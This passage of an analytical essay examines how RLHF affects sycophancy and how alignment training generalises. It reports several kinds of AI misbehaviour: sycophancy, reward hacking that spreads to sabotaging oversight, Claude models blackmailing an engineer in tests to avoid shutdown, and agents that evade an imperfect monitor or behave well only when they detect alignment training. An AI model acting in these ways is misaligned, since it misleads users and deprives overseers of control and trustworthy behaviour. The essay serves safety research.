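Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let p be the starting probability of agreeing, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree and answers that don't. Training to the tilted distribution changes the probability of agreeing by

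p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where Z is the overall average of exp(r/β). If agreeing answers always score 1 point higher and β = 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 40% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%, so a model that rarely gives in to begin with has some protection.

Average scores can be a misleading guide to whether training will increase sycophancy. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the most charming 10% score 3. Corrections then score higher on average, 1 against 0.3. If 20% of answers agree with the user before training, that share falls to 17% at β = 2, but stronger optimisation raises it to 21% at β = 1 and 58% at β = 0.5. A developer who tested only mild optimisation, such as β = 2, would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

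Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to raters who favour agreement. Such gaps were common in their experiments and predicted whether agreement rose or fell.

### Whether better feedback would be enough

A defender of the formal descriptions can reply that these are all faults in r, and that the tilted distribution and everything derived from it would still apply with a better reward. For example, if the reward model also received a description of the user, the same formulas would apply to each user, and much of the hidden context would be included in the model's input.

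Some richer reward models help. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a distribution of scores for each output instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some raters had chosen the more helpful output and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which standard each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers used its average score, but 13.4% when they used the first percentile, a very pessimistic estimate. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement therefore came from choosing to be cautious when raters' standards conflict.

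Such a decision isn't always obvious. In the Pell Grant example, a pessimistic rule leaves the grants out if we describe including them as a gain of 20 for some students and a loss of 1 for the rest, but it includes them if we describe leaving them out as a loss of 20 for the students who need them. Both descriptions fit the same comparisons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that methods designed to respect diverse views can still select one acceptable answer and discard the others.

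Asking people to rate outputs on a scale would supply some of the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary regression on accurate ratings recovers the average value, even with hidden context. But the PRISM figures suggest that people's ratings are quite unstable, and one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's.

Modelling what raters can see also helps, but it has limits. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations in which the training method was given the rater's beliefs. It found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's choices were compatible with several different rewards. If two outcomes look identical to the rater, the developer can learn only an average of their values from the rater's choices, however many comparisons are collected. With real raters,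 the developer would also have to find out what the raters believe.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into preference comparisons, so no amount of preference data can remove it. This is true of further comparisons from the same raters, but other information could still help. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising. In the example with charming answers at β = 0.5, subtracting 0.86 from the score of every agreeing answer would bring agreement back to 20%. But to avoid penalising agreement with users who are right, developers need to know which users are wrong, and they can't learn that from the raters' choices.

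Some direct evidence supports using better-informed judges. The rerun with full passages is one example, although its judge was a reward model. In another, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, which made them more accurate and much less likely to mislead people when they were wrong. There is less evidence on helping human raters. Researchers have tried giving them AI-written critiques, tests and debates, but Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work hasn't measured whether the help exposes subtle, persuasive errors.

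After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would change more than the reward. It would test for sycophancy before each release and let testers' concerns block a launch even when the user data looked good.

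## What is left out: how training generalises

The tilted distribution is the best policy for each prompt separately. Developers train the model on a fixed collection of prompts, but users write different ones, which the formulas don't cover. The network answers these new prompts with the same weights that training changed, so its behaviour on them depends on properties of the network that the reward and the penalty don't determine.

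### Many networks with the same training behaviour

The objective J depends on a network's weights only through the probabilities they produce on the training prompts. Two networks that give the same probabilities there have the same average score and the same KL divergence, however much they differ on other prompts. They can differ a lot, because a network has far more weights than there are training prompts. InstructGPT's policy was trained on 31,000 prompts, and even a small language model has around a billion weights.

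A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose every prompt has one true and one false answer, and the log-odds that the model gives the true one are

w₁ + w₂u,

where u is 1 if the user would like the true answer and −1 if the user would rather hear the false one. The weight w₁ measures how much the model favours truth, and w₂ how much it favours pleasing the user. In every training prompt, u is 1. The reward model scores the true answer 2 points higher, β is 1, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. The target log-odds are then 2, and any two weights that sum to 2 reach the target exactly:

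| w₁ | w₂ | True answers in training | True answers when the user wants the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The path of training determines which of these the network reaches. On the training prompts, both weights affect the log-odds equally, so each update raises them by the same amount. A network that starts with both weights at 0 ends at (1, 1). A network that starts at (1, −1) behaves the same as the first on the training prompts before training, but it ends at (2, 0). In both cases, training doesn't change behaviour on the other kind of prompt.

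Training can also make that behaviour worse. Suppose the network represents the user's wishes three times as strongly, so that u is 3 or −3. Both weights start at zero, but the second now grows three times as fast as the first, and they end at (0.2, 0.6). When the user wants the false answer, the log-odds are 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6, and the model gives the true answer only 17% of the time, down from 50% before training.

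The KL penalty doesn't help determine how the policy behaves on prompts outside training, because developers compute it, like the reward, on the training prompts. They could apply it to extra prompts without scoring the answers, but this would only keep the policy close to the reference model's behaviour on those prompts.

Small random differences between runs can also matter. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, 60 times from the same starting weights, with the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model was asked what reward it wanted, from 0 to 9, and was given that reward. The runs produced very different characters, including a party loyalist, one that claimed human-like feelings and one that wrote hyphenated word salad. Half the runs used a different wording of the reward question, but the results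 also varied among runs with the same wording. Because each model set its own rewards, the rewards diverged along with the policies, so the experiment doesn't show that one fixed reward would produce such different characters.

### Being helpful and seeming helpful

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same problem. It argues that if a developer knows only that a model was trained to predict text, they can't safely use it for anything, because it could behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar inputs. The developer also needs a theory of what the network has learned. The paper explores the theory that a pretrained model predicts the world through "cameras", the processes that collect its training text, and that fine-tuning conditions those predictions on something.

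On this theory, a reward for helpfulness can't distinguish a helpful AI from a pretender that writes the same answers in training. Suppose, in the Bayesian account, that the pretrained model treats the helpful AI as 99 times as likely as the pretender. If the pretender gave a bad answer 1% of the time, 500 good answers in a row would multiply its odds by 0.99^500, or about 0.007, making the helpful AI about 15,000 times as likely. If the pretender misbehaved only in situations that never came up in training, all 500 of its answers would be good too. Its odds would stay at 1 to 99, and more training of the same kind wouldn't change them.

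Choosing the reward more carefully removes some of this ambiguity. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a person for the probability that an output has some property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, exp(r) is then the probability itself, and the tilted distribution is exactly what Bayes' theorem gives after observing that the person judged the property to be present. But the developer can still condition only on observations, such as a camera showing a diamond in a vault or a rater approving an answer, which don't guarantee that the diamond is there or that the answer deserves approval.

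Two explanations can fit the data equally well without being equally likely. In the calculation above, the helpful author stayed 99 times as likely as the pretender throughout, so a good enough prior could make the pretender very unlikely. The odds then depend on pretraining rather than the reward, and developers have some influence over pretraining, as Anthropic's experiments below suggest. In rare situations with high stakes, though, even a 1% chance of the pretender may be too much.

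Another reply is that RLHF may not condition a predictor at all. Exact conditioning would preserve variety among equally good outputs, and real training often loses it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this loss may be a sign of other departures from the theory, and they are unsure whether prediction is the best frame for RLHF. If it isn't, their list of alternatives may be wrong, but the two-weight example still applies, because it doesn't depend on any claim about authors or predictions.

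### Whether reward becomes the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a network trained to maximise reward does not necessarily have reward as its goal. In policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, the reward is a number that sets the size and direction of a change to the weights. This change strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not involve the reward.

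Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to update its network whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because it has never acted in order to get the button pressed. It might even avoid seizing the button, because a robot that came to care about the button would stop putting rubbish away.

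The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can have only one. Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but points out that it selects equally for everything that coincides with high reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy don't settle whether training produces reward optimisers, because they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

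Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human choices, objected in the comments. He argued that a system which understands its situation well will usually earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach over time. Steve Byrnes replied that this overlooks how incomplete an agent's exploration is. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to value the task instead of the reward only if the two agreed perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Byrnes disagreed, because doing the task and getting the reward might coincide in the agent's first experiences. The agent could then come to care about the task and avoid the experiences that would change this.

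The two-weight example supports both views. Suppose that in 1% of the training prompts the user wants the false answer, and the reward model scores that answer 2 points higher than the true one. The only optimal pair of weights is now (0, 2), which puts all the weight on pleasing the user. As Christiano argues, even rare disagreements determine the optimum. But the rare prompts contribute only 1/99 as much to each update as the common ones. If training takes 100 small updates to reach some level of performance on the common prompts, it takes about 9,900 to reach the same level on the rare ones. A run that stops after a few hundred updates leaves the model close to (1, 1), as Turner's view would suggest.

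Turner's argument is therefore stronger for short training runs with few errors in the reward, and Christiano's for long runs with systematic errors. Language models also complicate the original argument, because their pretraining text discusses reward and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning updates can then strengthen reasoning about reward. Turner's essay mentions this difference but does not analyse it. Critics add that a simple algorithm such as PPO can train a network that does its own planning, and that this network could plan to obtain reward.

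The earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguished the objective used in training from any objective the trained system pursues. Chris van Merwijk, one of its co-authors, commented that it already contained the essay's basic point. Turner replied that the paper still called the reward function an objective, and that reward is better understood as a schedule of updates. This part of the dispute is mostly about words. The substantive claim is that a reward function doesn't by itself determine what a trained network will aim at, and this follows from the underdetermination that both sides accept.

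Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse in this debate. Reward hacking means getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means reasoning about what would get high reward and acting on it. A model can do either without the other. A boat in a racing game that circles for points is reward hacking, though it has no concept of a reward. A model that considers cheating on a coding task, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the task properly is reward-seeking without hacking.

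That last model earns the same reward on the original task as one that never considered cheating, so their scores on it can't be used to distinguish them. The two would probably behave differently on a task where cheating was safe.

### When cheating in training spreads

A model that learns reward hacking on one kind of task, by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored, might learn only that trick, or it might become less trustworthy in general. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

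In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared versions of two models that had learned to reward hack with versions that hadn't. After training, the hacking version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, sabotaged oversight more often than before, while the comparison version did so less often. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of reward hacking. Both the hacking version and its comparison scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but an internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona became more active in the hacking version.

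The spread was therefore partial and depended on the model and the test. The rise in the internal feature might be an early sign of trouble that the test missed, or it might have no practical effect. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites further research suggesting that reward hacking could generalise to deception, sabotage of research and autonomous cyberattacks.

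Hu and colleagues warn that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead send the updates from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this prevented reward hacking, including kinds that the monitors couldn't detect, while the models still learned the intended task. The result suggests that detected and undetected hacks relied on some of the same parameters. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, but they are a clear example of behaviour after training depending on where the network stores what it learns.

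#### Changing the frame

The wording of the training prompt can also change what a model learns from the same behaviour. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for an unwanted behaviour, such as cheating, and remove it afterwards. The model can then learn to cheat when told to, rather than to cheat in general. Anthropic's report on the method describes two other studies from 2025. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can prevent emergent misalignment, and Azarbal and colleagues found that using it during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking.

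This might work because the instruction leaves the model much less to learn, and so less to carry over to other prompts. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a response it already gives with probability p, the push on the log-odds of that response is 1 − p. If the model would cheat 10% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.90 to 0.05.

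The same reasoning predicts the reverse effect for good behaviour. A well-behaved response is more surprising after an instruction to be ruthless, so training on that combination should teach more. In the study described next, Anthropic researchers found that adding such an instruction before well-behaved responses during training reduced later misbehaviour more than leaving it out.

But Anthropic's report found only a noisy correlation between how strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour and how well it inoculates against that behaviour, so good prompts are hard to choose in advance. In some cases, further passes through the data weakened the protection.

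### Training on the test and training on reasons

The most detailed experiments on how alignment training carries over are those of Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured this with three kinds of test, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged the results:

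| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the model declining to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is the most surprising because misbehaviour fell by only a third, even though every example showed the right action in a situation very close to the tests. The researchers produced the better responses in the third row by adding instructions about values when generating the data, then removed those instructions before training.

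The advice data were much less like the tests, because in them the model only talks to a person who has to make a decision, whereas in the tests it acts on its own and uses tools. Training on the advice data still matched the best result, with about a 28th of the text.

The approaches differed more on a separate automated assessment of other situations. Training on dilemmas like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour there, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test distribution can be risky because it hides a problem without fixing much of it. They saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

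The comparison doesn't isolate one cause, because Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this rewriting, misaligned choices rose to 19%, so the quality of the reasoning mattered at least as much as the type of situation. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning because it is faster, but Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects.

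#### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have generalised to it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to act as it had learned to in pretraining. They favour the third, because almost all the safety data had been ordinary chat without tools, and misbehaviour fell during further reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

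The same thing happened in the two-weight example when training left behaviour on the unfamiliar prompts unchanged. The researchers therefore tried to change the prior directly by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. A large, well-constructed set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a separate comparison, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

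The researchers also added descriptions of tools that were no use for the requests to ordinary chat prompts, and made the background instructions more varied. Performance on the blackmail and sabotage tests then improved noticeably faster, even though the users' messages stayed the same.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that. They also admit that they can't fully explain why the methods work.

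#### How often it carries over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team investigates misbehaviour in deployed models, so it may see failures more often than successes, but it also sees problems that standard tests miss.

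Other results are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, which probably favoured broader solutions than training on a single test would.

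OpenAI researchers reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that call for traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, after only 100 training steps. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

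Lindsey's assessment is compatible with these findings. Alignment training can generalise widely, but a method that generalises for one model or data set may not for another, and so far researchers have mostly learned whether it will by testing it.

### How far formal accounts get

A formal account of generalisation has to describe how an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. For a small step, this takes one line. Training on output y to prompt x, with advantage A and step size η, changes the weights by ηA∇log π(y|x). The log-probability of another output y′ to another prompt x′ then changes by about

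ηA · ⟨∇log π(y′|x′), ∇log π(y|x)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for an overlap, found by multiplying the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adding up the results. If the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction, reinforcing one makes the other more likely. If the overlap is zero, nothing carries over.

The formula gives the right answers when applied to log-odds in the two-weight example. The slopes are (1, 1) for training prompts and (1, −1) for prompts where the user wants the false answer, so the overlap is 1 − 1 = 0 and behaviour on those prompts doesn't change. When the network represents the user's wishes three times as strongly, the slopes become (1, 3) and (1, −3). The overlap is then 1 − 9 = −8, compared with 1 + 9 = 10 between two training prompts, so raising the log-odds by 2 in training lowers them by 1.6 on the other prompts.

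This explains in principle why the starting network matters so much, since pretraining largely determines which outputs share weights. It also fits the advice experiment, if advising someone against blackmail and declining to commit it use the same parts of the network. But nobody predicted that result from the overlaps. In a large network the overlaps change during training, and calculating them requires knowing which prompts to check. A developer who already knew which unfamiliar situations would go wrong could test the network on them directly, without calculating the overlaps.

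Other accounts track traits instead of individual outputs. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models by computations that influence their actions and gain or lose influence through selection in training. The covariance between whether an output has a trait and the output's score measures how strongly training selects for that trait. In the four-output example, only D invents a fact, so the covariance for that trait is 0.05 × (3 − 0.75) = 0.11. Dividing by β gives the approximate change in how often the trait appears. At β = 10, the estimated rise is 1.1 percentage points and the exact rise is 1.2.

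Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a fuller framework, called trait selection decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper, written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports that the framework worked across several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could show which part of training is making a bad trait more common, which the formula for the optimum doesn't show. A covariance on the training prompts still can't show how the trait will appear elsewhere, because two traits that always occur together in training have the same covariance with the score.

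In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) reasons from incentives instead. An agent earns reward for completing a mission and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the mission is worth 1, breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, and the penalty is 2. Breaking the rule adds 0.5 to the expected reward from the mission, and the expected penalty is twice the chance of being caught, so the agent earns more by breaking the rule whenever that chance is below 25%. If training improves the agent's evasion until the monitor catches 20% of violations instead of 30%, breaking the rule becomes the better policy, and more training then makes the agent less safe.

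Adding separate alignment training may not fix this. If an agent can tell the two kinds of training apart, it earns the most reward by obeying the rules in alignment training and breaking them in the other kind. Baum argues that this could explain how a model can understand safety rules when asked about them and still ignore them during a cyberattack.

This analysis makes a definite prediction about what reward favours, but again only at the optimum. The prediction applies to a network only if training gets close to that optimum and the network learns to distinguish the contexts. The analysis also does not settle which set of habits the agent would follow in a situation that resembles neither kind of training.
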